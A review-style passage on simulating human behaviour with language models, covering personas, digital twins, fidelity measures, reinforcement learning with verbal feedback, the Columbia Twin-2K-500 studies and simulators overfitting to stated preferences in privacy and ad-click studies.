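# Simulating human behaviour with language models and improving fidelity through verbal feedback

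## What it means to simulate a person with a language model

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies mostly turn these programs into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks, but researchers also use them to stand in for people. A *simulator* is a language model made to respond as a person would, usually one particular person. A simulator that uses data about a real, identified person to respond as that person is a *digital twin*. A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely its responses match those of the people it stands for, on a stated measure. Much of the research is about which measure to use.

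### Inputs, outputs and uses

A simulator works from a text prompt, and the part that describes the person is called the *persona*. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which defends simulation as a research method. It can also be as long as the transcript of a two-hour interview. The prompt may add a history, such as the person's earlier survey answers or old messages, and it always contains a situation, such as a question with answer options, a remark that calls for a reply, or a sum of money to share with a stranger. The model then produces a survey answer, a message or a choice. Most personas consist of what people say about themselves, and a simulator can follow these statements so closely that it fails to reproduce what those people do.

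Kang's (2026) Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, describes two uses for simulated people. Social scientists use them as study participants who fill in questionnaires, make moral judgments and play economic games. Kang reports that a human participant from a commercial platform commonly costs between $18 and $61 an hour, and a simulated one about two cents. Anthis and colleagues think simulated participants are already good enough for pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm. Developers of AI assistants use simulated users as conversation partners during training, so they don't have to recruit people for every round. If the simulated users are politer and more compliant than real ones, the assistant learns from conversations that real users would not have. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026)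 mentions two further roles, the patient in clinical settings and the student in educational software.

Not all simulations need to copy a particular person. To forecast a survey, a researcher needs only the right proportion of each answer in a population. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a model a description of a group and having it predict how the group's answers divide. A developer who wants to try out an assistant may need only a generic user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reproduces a widely used kind of role-play prompt that requests responses "that a user might give in this scenario". A digital twin has a harder task because, as *AI YOU Town* (2026) points out, it must follow one person over time as preferences change, whereas a demographic persona captures the tendencies of a group at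 one moment.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer a simple way to see the difference between predicting a population's answers and predicting each person's. If we randomly reassign a simulator's predictions for one question among a thousand people, the average and spread stay exactly the same. A pollster would notice no change, even though the predictions now belong to the wrong people.

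### Prompting and training

Researchers can make a language model simulate a person by prompting it or by training it. With prompting, the researcher writes the persona, the history and the situation into the prompt and asks for the person's response. This leaves the model unchanged, needs no training data and works with any model on the market. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it responds more like people do.

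The starting point matters on either route. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large base model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had received further training gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. This further training, called *post-training*, turns a base model into an assistant, and the same techniques can also produce a simulator.

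One of them is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect example texts and adjust the weights until the model reproduces such texts more readily, word by word. The examples are good answers if the model is meant to be an assistant, but they can be texts real people wrote if it is meant to be a simulator. For instance, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trains a model on a user's conversations with a role-playing chatbot to produce the user's side.

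In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts. Each complete attempt, whether a reply or a whole conversation, is called a *rollout*. Each rollout receives a *scalar reward*, a single number that measures how good it was, and training makes rollouts with high rewards more likely. SFT shows the model what to write, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning also shows it what to avoid.

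A common version is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which, according to *OR Else* (2026), first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a work of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the model writes a group of *G* rollouts, and each rollout *i*, with reward *r*, gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a simulator writes four replies to the same remark and they earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training raises the probability of the words in the two better replies and lowers it for the two worse ones. Every word in a reply gets the same advantage, even if some phrases are better than others. If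 all four replies earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A program can check a sum but not whether a complaint sounds like something a particular customer would write, so researchers often get the reward from an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or criticises another model's output. Judges have biases of their own. The best known is that their verdicts can depend on the order in which two answers appear. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026, though all five it tested still had a bias related to answer length. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

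### Why assistants make poor people

Most simulators are assistant models instructed to play someone else. Post-training has rewarded these models for being helpful, informed and polite, which people often are not.

Anthis and colleagues give the 11–20 game as an example. Each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people spread their choices much more widely, with a median of 17.

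Kang gives an example in which a traveller has a private list of ten wishes, one of which is for outdoor seating because of COVID, and a travel assistant opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human participant replied in a few words, saying they were fine and thanking the assistant, and so did a base model. The assistant model, playing the traveller, wrote that it was in town for the day, wanted recommendations, and would prefer COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, assistant models expressed on average between 2.8 and 6.6 of their assigned wishes per message, while human participants expressed 0.9. Some of that gap is an artefact, because assistant models copy the wording of the list, which makes their wishes easier for the annotating model to detect, but the replies to the greeting suggest that some of the gap is real.

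Ignorance is hard to simulate as well. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, observe that base and assistant models both struggle to "unknow" what their training text contained. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them, which is a problem for simulating pupils.

From the contrast between the two types of model Kang draws a strong conclusion: much of the failure that researchers report comes from instructing assistant models to role-play, and is no limit of language models in general. The argument starts from what a base model learns. Write *c* for the conversation so far, *u* for the next utterance, and *z* for the speaker, with his or her beliefs, mood and aims. Then the probability of an utterance is an average over possible speakers:

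$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

A base model is trained on text by an enormous number of authors, so to predict that text well it must behave like a mixture of them. Post-training then rewards one manner of speaking, which narrows the mixture towards a single helpful voice. When the post-trained model is instructed to play a user, it produces that voice's version of how a user ought to behave.

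Kang's remedy is the *backstory*, a first-person life story that a base model generates from an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself". The researcher puts the story before a survey question, and the model continues the text as the same narrator. To imitate a real population, the researcher pairs human respondents with the backstories whose demographic traits fit them best. On three Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion, this method came closer to the human distribution of answers than earlier kinds of persona did.

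Kang and colleagues tested this contrast directly by having seven open base models and their assistant versions continue real conversations. They used MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two bodies of text from 0 to 1. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the assistant versions scored well below that. The researchers also tested a "tandem" arrangement, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model picks one without changing it. This preserved nearly all of the base model's variety.

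Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, none newer than 2025, on a scale where 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly and 100 is a perfect forecast of the human distribution. The best assistant model scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. Post-training added up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divided questions. That loss fits Kang's account rather well. The assistant models' higher scores are weaker evidence against the account than they first appear, because these models stated the percentage of the group that would choose each option instead of playing a person, and such forecasting suits a well-informed assistant.

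The evidence is mixed on which kind of model to start training from. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that simulators of users were generally better when training started from a base model. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* had LLM judges pick the human reply out of a pair, and they never picked a reply from an assistant model without extra training. After the same light training on one user's messages, two judges picked the reply from the larger of two models 47% and 55% of the time if it had started as an assistant, and 36% and 45% if it had started as a base model. The starting point made little difference for the smaller model. This comparison covers only two users, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that training can remove much of the assistant's manner. Kang's argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the most common practice, simply instructing a model to role-play,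 than as a rule about which model to start from.

### Measuring fidelity

The results above rest on different measures, and the measures can disagree about the same simulator. The plainest is the share of matching answers. For answers on a scale, *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted answer and the real one. *Correlation across people* shows whether the people for whom the simulator predicts high answers are the ones who give them: 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none. A match of *distributions* ignores individuals and compares the proportions of each answer. Hu and colleagues' score is of this type. In its basic form it is

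$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the predicted one and *U* an even spread over the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences in proportion, option by option.

If 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question, a simulator that always predicts yes is 80% accurate but doesn't distinguish the people who said yes from those who said no. The table compares it with two other invented simulators, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

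| Simulator | Matching answers | Mean absolute error | Correlation across people | Distribution score *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 80% | 0.20 | undefined (no variation) | 33 |
| Says no for 20 people at random | 68% on average | 0.32 on average | about 0 | 100 |
| Says no for 20 people, 12 of them rightly | 84% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 100 |

The random simulator matches the population's proportions of yes and no answers exactly, but it is less accurate than the simulator that always says yes, because it gives most of its noes to people who said yes. The simulator in the last row can partly predict who says no. Its accuracy is only four points higher than that of always saying yes, and only the correlation shows the difference clearly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the general point that a twin can pass at one level of comparison and fail at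 another.

Published studies seldom guard against this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers. Researchers checked only averages in 35 of them and distributions in 11. Only six papers compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. All six used average error or agreement, and making the same prediction for everyone can score high on such measures. None reported how well that prediction would have done. Correlation can also overstate a simulator's accuracy if researchers compute it across questions. Nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so a simulator that has learned only the average answer to each question will seem to predict each person's answers. To avoid this, researchers have to compute the correlation across people, separately for each question.

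People do not always give the same answer twice, so *test-retest agreement*, how often people repeat their answers when asked again later, is a more realistic target than a perfect match. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites simulators built from interviews and surveys that matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, while the people themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

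A conversation rarely has one right reply to match, so researchers often test whether a judge can tell the simulator from the human. The judge may be another model, a stranger or, in one study that *Who are you?* (2026) describes, somebody who knows the person. If judges choose between a real and a simulated reply, a fooling rate of 50% means they are guessing, and a higher rate is no improvement. Kang and colleagues discuss a model that judges took for the human 70% of the time, and remark that these judges were telling the two apart quite well but attaching the wrong label. A model can get such a result by always giving the most typically human reply, without the variety that real people show.

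A judge's score can also serve as the reward in training. Suppose a judge gives a simulated customer's complaint 0.6. GRPO can use that score to make the complaint more or less likely than the others in its group. But in presenting DITTO, a model they trained with written criticism, Sun and colleagues argue that the score alone gives hardly any hint of what was wrong, such as the customer being too polite, or how to fix it. *Verbal feedback*, which is criticism in words, can identify the fault. If the judge writes "That was too polite", the simulated customer can leave out the apology and keep the complaint on the next attempt.

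## The Columbia digital twins and the limits of personal detail

Before training a simulator with criticism, researchers can try the simpler step of telling the model more about the person. A group based mostly at Columbia University tested this on an unusually large scale. The group gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, but these twins predicted people's answers to new questions only a little better than twins given almost no information about them.

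### The dataset and the new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, introduced Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans. The four rounds of surveys took participants about two and a half hours on average. More than half of the questions (279) come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and shopping. One participant, for example, disagreed strongly that she was talkative and said she would buy a large bottle of Purex detergent for $5.98. The fourth round repeated some earlier questions, so the dataset also shows how consistently people answer.

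Making a twin from these records requires no training. The researcher pastes about 128,000 characters of a participant's questions and answers into the prompt and asks the model to answer a new question as that person. In the first test, the twins were 72% accurate on questions left out of the prompt, which was 88% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. But the test did not compare the twins with simpler personas, and it relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training text.

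Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The paper has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to the publisher's news release on Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The studies covered subjects such as hiring, privacy, luxury goods, political donations and hidden fees. The researchers pre-registered the studies, filing their plans and 164 outcomes before collecting the data. In all, 1,784 people took part, most of them in several studies. Each person's twin, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions as that person, in the same randomly assigned version of each study.

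### What the personal detail added

Peng and colleagues calculated the accuracy of each twin's answer by dividing its difference from the person's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. They then compared the full persona with a persona of 14 demographic facts, an empty persona that was the same for everyone, and random answers.

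| Persona | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The full record scored only 0.014 higher than the empty persona, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Its lead over the demographic persona was small enough to be due to chance.

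The full record did help tell people apart, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still weak, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

The correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-record twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the full-record twins are in the right order. Something close to this happened in the study that asked about lack of control, where the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

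The empty persona had no information about any participant, yet its answers still had a correlation of 0.080 with theirs. This can happen because participants often saw different versions of a question, and a model can predict which version will get higher answers. The same effect could account for much of one of the twins' better results, a correlation of 0.546 in a study where people read stories and predicted the mood of the next chapter. Participants read different stories, so a twin could do well by judging the story, without any information about the reader.

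The average twin answer was about a third of a standard deviation away from the average human answer, which the researchers estimate is about the error to expect from asking ten people. The difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins did reproduce some relationships between measures. For example, people who score high on a scale of "consumer minimalism" prefer sparsely furnished flats, and so did their twins. Twins that are poor copies of individuals might therefore still help a researcher find out whether a questionnaire predicts a preference.

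Peng and colleagues also tested whether other set-ups would do better. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero gave the best correlation, 0.232. Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1, though the survey format differed from the single questions in its training. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well as the record itself, so evidently either the twins made little use of the remaining detail or it contained little useful information.

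### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five. They pre-registered the outcomes but no hypotheses about these patterns, so this analysis is exploratory. The evidence is much better for some patterns than for others.

The best supported is *insufficient individuation*, meaning that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the empty persona's answers than to those of the people they stood for. In the study of online privacy, about 1,200 participants each read one of six descriptions of advertising practices and rated how much it violated their privacy. For the three mildest practices, all of the roughly 600 twins answered "not at all", while the human averages were 1.7, 2.1 and 2.7 on a scale that starts at 1. For the other three, the twins' answers varied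 but had almost no correlation with those of their human counterparts. The twins still ranked the six practices in nearly the same order as people did, so they would have been useful to a company that wanted only the ranking.

The differences between twins depend heavily on demographics, which the researchers call *stereotyping*. In the study of hidden fees, 400 participants said whether the government should regulate pricing. Each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative lowered human support by 0.44 points out of seven. Among the twins, the drop works out at about 0.97 points, more than twice as much. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports the same tendency from tests at the Pew Research Center, where simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

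*Representation bias* means that the twins are more accurate for some people than for others. Across all outcomes, they were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This pattern comes from pooling the studies and may barely appear in a single one. In the hiring study, the researchers' planned comparisons by gender, race and age showed only slight differences. Pew's results suggest larger gaps in political surveys. Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

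The hiring study gives a clearer example of the fourth distortion, *ideological bias*. Participants read four job advertisements, and in two of them an algorithm screened the applications. People rated firms that used an algorithm 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale for how sociable they would be as workplaces, while their twins rated them only about 0.09 points lower. People also doubted that the algorithm would find the best applicants, but the twins barely did. The algorithm affected people's and twins' willingness to apply about equally. The researchers think the twins generally tend to favour technology and also have a "pro-human" tendency to think well of people.

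The second label is less convincing because its evidence includes the twins' greater agreement that people should take care of themselves, which the survey offered as the alternative to government help for the poor.

The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Participants in the fee study also had to pick the correct definition of charges such as a "resort fee" or a "concession recovery fee". People got 52% right and their twins got 99.9%, even though the prompt had instructed the model to answer while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

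The twins showed some human biases, but often in tasks where their human counterparts did not. People tend to stick with the default option, as a famous experiment on organ donation demonstrated. The twins showed a strong default effect when given that experiment's original wording, and 88% of them stayed registered as donors when that was the default. Their human counterparts showed no significant effect. In a second task, which adapted an experiment on green electricity and changed the names of the energy companies, people showed a clear default effect and the twins did not. The model's training data probably included the organ donation experiment, and the model reproduced the published result. That makes twins risky for testing theories, because they may reproduce a famous finding even when living participants no longer show it.

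Neither the twins nor the human participants showed the "compromise effect", a preference for the middle option. Peng and colleagues also count its absence in the twins as a sign of excessive rationality, but it does not show that the twins were more rational than the participants.

### Predicting the average answer

The first test of Twin-2K-500 made the twins look good, and the later studies made them look poor. Ahn and colleagues explain the difference by asking how well someone could do without knowing anything about the person. They start from the *item mean*, the average human answer to one question (an "item"). Any answer is then the item mean plus that person's deviation from it:

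$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_i + d_{pi}$$

Here *z* is person *p*'s answer to item *i*. Suppose the average fairness rating for a resort fee is 3 and one participant rates it 5. The deviation of 2 is the only part of that rating that is specific to the participant.

The researchers tested two things in four datasets. They compared the accuracy of the model with that of a baseline that gives everybody the item mean, computed from the answers of other participants. They also subtracted the item means from both the predictions and the real answers, and measured how much of the variation in people's deviations the model could account for. This is the squared correlation between the real and the predicted deviations:

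$$R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}(d_{pi}, \hat{d}_{pi})^2$$

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate every time, which shows that a prediction method can reach an accuracy between 70% and 80% without knowing anything about the individual. This also explains why the twins looked good at first. In the researchers' reconstruction of the original test, the twins reached 89% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, and the item mean reached 93%. The item mean can't replace the twins in practice, because computing it requires having already run the survey.

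The personas add some information about the individual to the twins' predictions, though very little. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in Columbia's new studies to other participants, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

People's inconsistent answers account for only part of what the twins failed to predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The remaining 39% was noise that no simulator could predict. The twins explained 5.3% of the total variance, or about 9% of the stable part.

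Of the 61 percentage points that are stable, 6.4 come from some people's general tendency to give higher ratings than others. The other 54.8 come from how individuals respond to particular questions. For example, a participant may answer most questions much like everyone else but find resort fees outrageous. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part.

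This is why more personal data may not help. A persona describes someone in general and can inform a particular answer only if it contains something related to the question. In Columbia's new studies, the share of deviations explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with 14 demographic facts, and to only 4.4% with the full record, which added hundreds of answers.

### Data, model or questions

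The poor results could come from records that contain too little, from a model that uses them badly, or from questions that the records aren't relevant to. Giving the same records to a conventional statistical method can help separate these explanations. Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Unlike the twins, it had to learn each outcome from other participants' real answers, and even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Ahn and colleagues also tested ridge regression, a form of linear prediction, which explained 9% of the deviations in the new studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500. Both methods might miss subtle patterns, but their results are so far below the 61% ceiling that the records are probably a large part of the problem.

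The model is also partly responsible, since ridge regression extracted two to three times as much predictive information from the same records. But the comparison puts the twins at a disadvantage, because they had not seen anyone's answers to the question. XGBoost needed about 180 real participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, so the twins are useful to a researcher who has no respondents.

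Training on human answers has not closed the gap. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that the Columbia group had fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers. In the new studies, its answers had 93% of the spread of human answers, compared with 63% for the original model. But they did not vary in the same way as people's answers, and the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as the original. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments explained 7.6% of the deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7% in the 40 left out of its training. A developer who checked only the spread of answers, or only the experiments used in training, would have thought the training had succeeded.

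The twins' performance depended heavily on the questions. On ten Twin-2K-500 items about support for policies, the twins recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 items outside that task, the figure was 0.4%, although people's answers to both sets were about equally stable. A record that includes party and ideology helps predict policy preferences, but is much less useful for predicting most other things. Ahn and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. People's own earlier answers to the same questions did far better, recovering 58% of the question-specific signal, but there are no earlier answers to a new question.

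Peng and colleagues note that earlier twins, built from two-hour interviews, reached a far higher correlation. That figure is not comparable with the Columbia twins' correlation because it was calculated across questions for each participant.

Researchers can also calibrate twins by using real people's answers to correct them. Ahn and colleagues cite one such method, which reduces bias in estimates for a whole population. A correction that adds the same amount to every twin's answer can fix a wrong average, but it doesn't change the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represent. To improve that correlation, researchers have to estimate how the errors differ from person to person. This requires real answers from enough people, which loses some of the savings from using twins.

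On this evidence, the main limit seems to be that the records don't match the questions, and the model's use of the records seems to be a smaller limit. Most of the Columbia personas consist of personality statements, and knowing that somebody is reserved and does a thorough job is little help in predicting whether she would mind an algorithm reading her job application. A shorter record with a few answers about work and computers might well predict her view better than another 500 questions about her character would.

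## What people say and what they do

A record can be relevant to the question and still mislead a simulator. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) describes a chatbot user aged between 18 and 29 who agreed that it usually bothered them when online companies asked for personal information, but who also reported often giving chatbots personal identifiers, such as a name, email address or phone number. A simulator given only the first answer would probably get the second one wrong.

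### Overfitting to stated preferences

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, value or would do, rather than what they actually choose. A simulator *overfits to stated preferences* when it follows a person's stated attitudes so closely that it behaves differently from the person.

Suppose a persona describes a woman as worried about her privacy, and the model has to predict whether she would tell a medical chatbot her symptoms. The model answers no because that best fits the description. In reality she might say yes because she always clicks through such requests, because she didn't read the notice, because a doctor's appointment costs money, or because it is two in the morning and her chest hurts. The prompt mentions none of these reasons. The persona can also work as an order, since developers train assistants to follow instructions and "You are concerned about privacy"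 looks like an instruction to act concerned.

A simple equation separates this fault from mere ignorance of the circumstances:

$$y = \beta a + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is what a person does, such as how much data she shares, *a* is her declared attitude, *s* is her habits and situation, and *ε* is chance. *β* is how much behaviour changes with attitude. A forecaster who knows only *a* can't predict everyone correctly, but can still learn that *β* is small and predict similar behaviour from worried and unworried people. An overfitted simulator responds as if *β* were large. The Columbia twins similarly exaggerated the effect of ideology on opinions.

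Overfitting usually means statistical overfitting, a failure to generalise from training examples. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, try to build simulated players that can predict people's choices in new economic games. They illustrate the problem with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. If people give between $6 and $9 out of $20, the prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" will reproduce their offers. It will also pass the standard check of predicting offers left out of the fitting, if they come from the same game. But it will fail in a $5 game, where no one can give $6. "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games. Statistical overfitting requires examples to fit, but a simulator can overfit to stated preferences without any training, even on the first question it answers.

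Caricature is closer, but it concerns groups. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a simulation as a caricature if its answers can be distinguished from those the model gives for an unspecified "person" and exaggerate what sets the persona apart at the expense of the topic. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, its answers were about identity, while those for the unspecified person were about computers. The researchers measured exaggeration on a scale where 0 is the unspecified person's answer on the topic and 1 is what the persona says when the prompt names no topic. Simulations of political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups were especially prone to caricature, as were simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. A caricature can come from a single demographic label, whereas overfitting to stated preferences starts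 from what an individual really said and can happen to somebody who fits no stereotype.

Test-retest agreement measures how consistent a person is over time, but it does not measure the gap between their attitudes and their conduct, which can be stable. For example, someone might say that privacy matters and still hand over their phone number, month after month.

### Privacy attitudes and privacy choices

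Researchers call the gap between people's privacy concerns and what they share the *privacy paradox*. To test how well simulators handle it, Flemings and Annavaram collected the answers of 1,000 people, 200 from each of five published studies. The studies covered medical consultations with chatbots, everyday chatbot use, chatbots in group chats and the permissions people give to AI agents. They used seven or ten data-sharing questions per person, for a total of 9,400 answers.

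The personas had up to three parts: demographics, which only three of the studies had published; previous experience, such as how often the person used AI; and general attitudes to privacy. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the questions as each person. An answer counted as correct if it matched the person's own exactly on a four- or five-point scale, or came within 15 points of it on a scale from 0 to 100.

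The best result was 40.4%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with experience and attitudes in the prompt. Random guessing on a five-point scale would score 20%. With no persona, the models averaged about 35% because they assumed a typical user and applied common privacy norms, so most of the improvement over chance did not come from information about the person. Adding experience and attitudes raised the average by 3.3 points. In the three studies with demographics, adding demographics, experience and attitudes together raised it by 4.7 points, while demographics alone made almost no difference.

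Attitudes to privacy ought to be the most useful part of the persona when the questions are about privacy. The percentages of correct answers for two of the models show that they were not clearly so:

| Persona | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Experience only | 39.3 | 37.8 |
| Attitudes only | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| Experience and attitudes | 40.3 | 39.0 |

Flemings and Annavaram report that, for many of the models and subject areas, predictions from attitudes alone were less accurate than predictions from experience alone. They attribute this to the privacy paradox, which some of the original studies had found among the same participants. The gap is small, though, and with Gemma it slightly favours attitudes, so the results suggest only that knowing what people say about privacy helps about as much as knowing how they use chatbots. Another possible explanation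 for the gap is that people who use chatbots every day have more occasions to tell them things, so questions about use may be closer to the questions in the test. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between the two explanations because they don't show the direction of the errors.

A better clue comes from comparing users grouped by how concerned about privacy they said they were and how familiar they were with AI. For very concerned people with moderate experience, the persona raised accuracy from 33.9% to 42.4%. For unconcerned people with a lot of experience, it raised accuracy only from 35.4% to 36.5%, the lowest result of any group. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share, when these users were more careful than that. If so, this is the kind of overfitting defined above, because the models reproduced the relaxed enthusiast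 that the persona described.

Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium changed its accuracy by less than a point. The researchers also tried prompts based on theories of how people make privacy decisions, including *bounded rationality*, the theory that people rely on shortcuts instead of weighing costs and benefits. None produced a clear gain. Reminding a model that people take shortcuts doesn't give it any information about which ones a particular person takes.

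PrivacySim measures "behaviour" only through questionnaire answers. Some participants reported their own habits and others said how they would feel about a described situation, but nobody watched them share anything. The study therefore compares general statements with more specific ones. The gap between either kind of statement and observed conduct could well be larger than the gap between the two.

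### Clicks and browsing

Advertisers observe what people do by counting clicks. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a week of data from a Google Ads campaign for a jelly product. The campaign showed its advertisement 974,423 times to five demographic groups and got 3,578 clicks, about one for every 270 showings. For each showing, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano received a short description of the user, giving age range, gender, parental status, income range and an interest in shopping, and predicted whether the user would click.

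With only that description and the advertisement in the prompt, the simulated users clicked 947,516 times, or 97% of the time. Adding personality, occupation and the date and time reduced the total only to 910,634. The researchers suggest that the model treated a click as a statement of preference. A person who likes shopping might like the product, but people looking at a web page mostly ignore the advertisements, a habit known as *banner blindness*. The personas included no stated attitude to jelly, so the model inferred a preference from the description. It otherwise made the same mistake of assuming that interest leads to action, without allowing for inattention.

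The remedy was to describe people's inattention in the prompt. The table gives the average error in predicted clicks per group per day. The actual average was 102 clicks.

| Method | Error in clicks |
|---|---|
| Demographics and time, with a warning that most users ignore advertisements | 153.5 |
| Detailed persona, with a typical click rate of 0.5% | 109.9 |
| No model, assuming that 0.2% of showings lead to a click | 51.1 |
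| Detailed persona, with a hint that younger adults ignore advertisements more | 37.7 |
| Demographics only, with the warning and the same hint | 24.9 |

A detailed persona made the result worse, and it added little accuracy for the Columbia twins. Choi and colleagues think extra attributes lead the model to infer more interest than the description supports.

The low error in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the hint gave away the main pattern in the data. In this campaign the two oldest groups clicked on 0.6% to 0.7% of showings and the three younger groups on 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers also compared all their prompts on the same week, and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other campaigns. The error was also sensitive to wording, rising from 24.9 to 35.2 when "tend to show much stronger" banner blindness was changed to "exhibit significantly more".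 The evidence that the model failed to account for inattention is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding a sentence about inattention reliably fixes the problem.

A simulator can also overemphasise one part of a persona at the expense of another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied Agent4Rec and SimUSER, two simulators that developers use to test recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or music. The simulators' personas describe a user's taste and an "activity" level, which should affect only how long the user keeps browsing. The researchers switched low-activity users to high activity without changing their tastes. Each user saw twenty recommendations, four to a page, with the best matches first.

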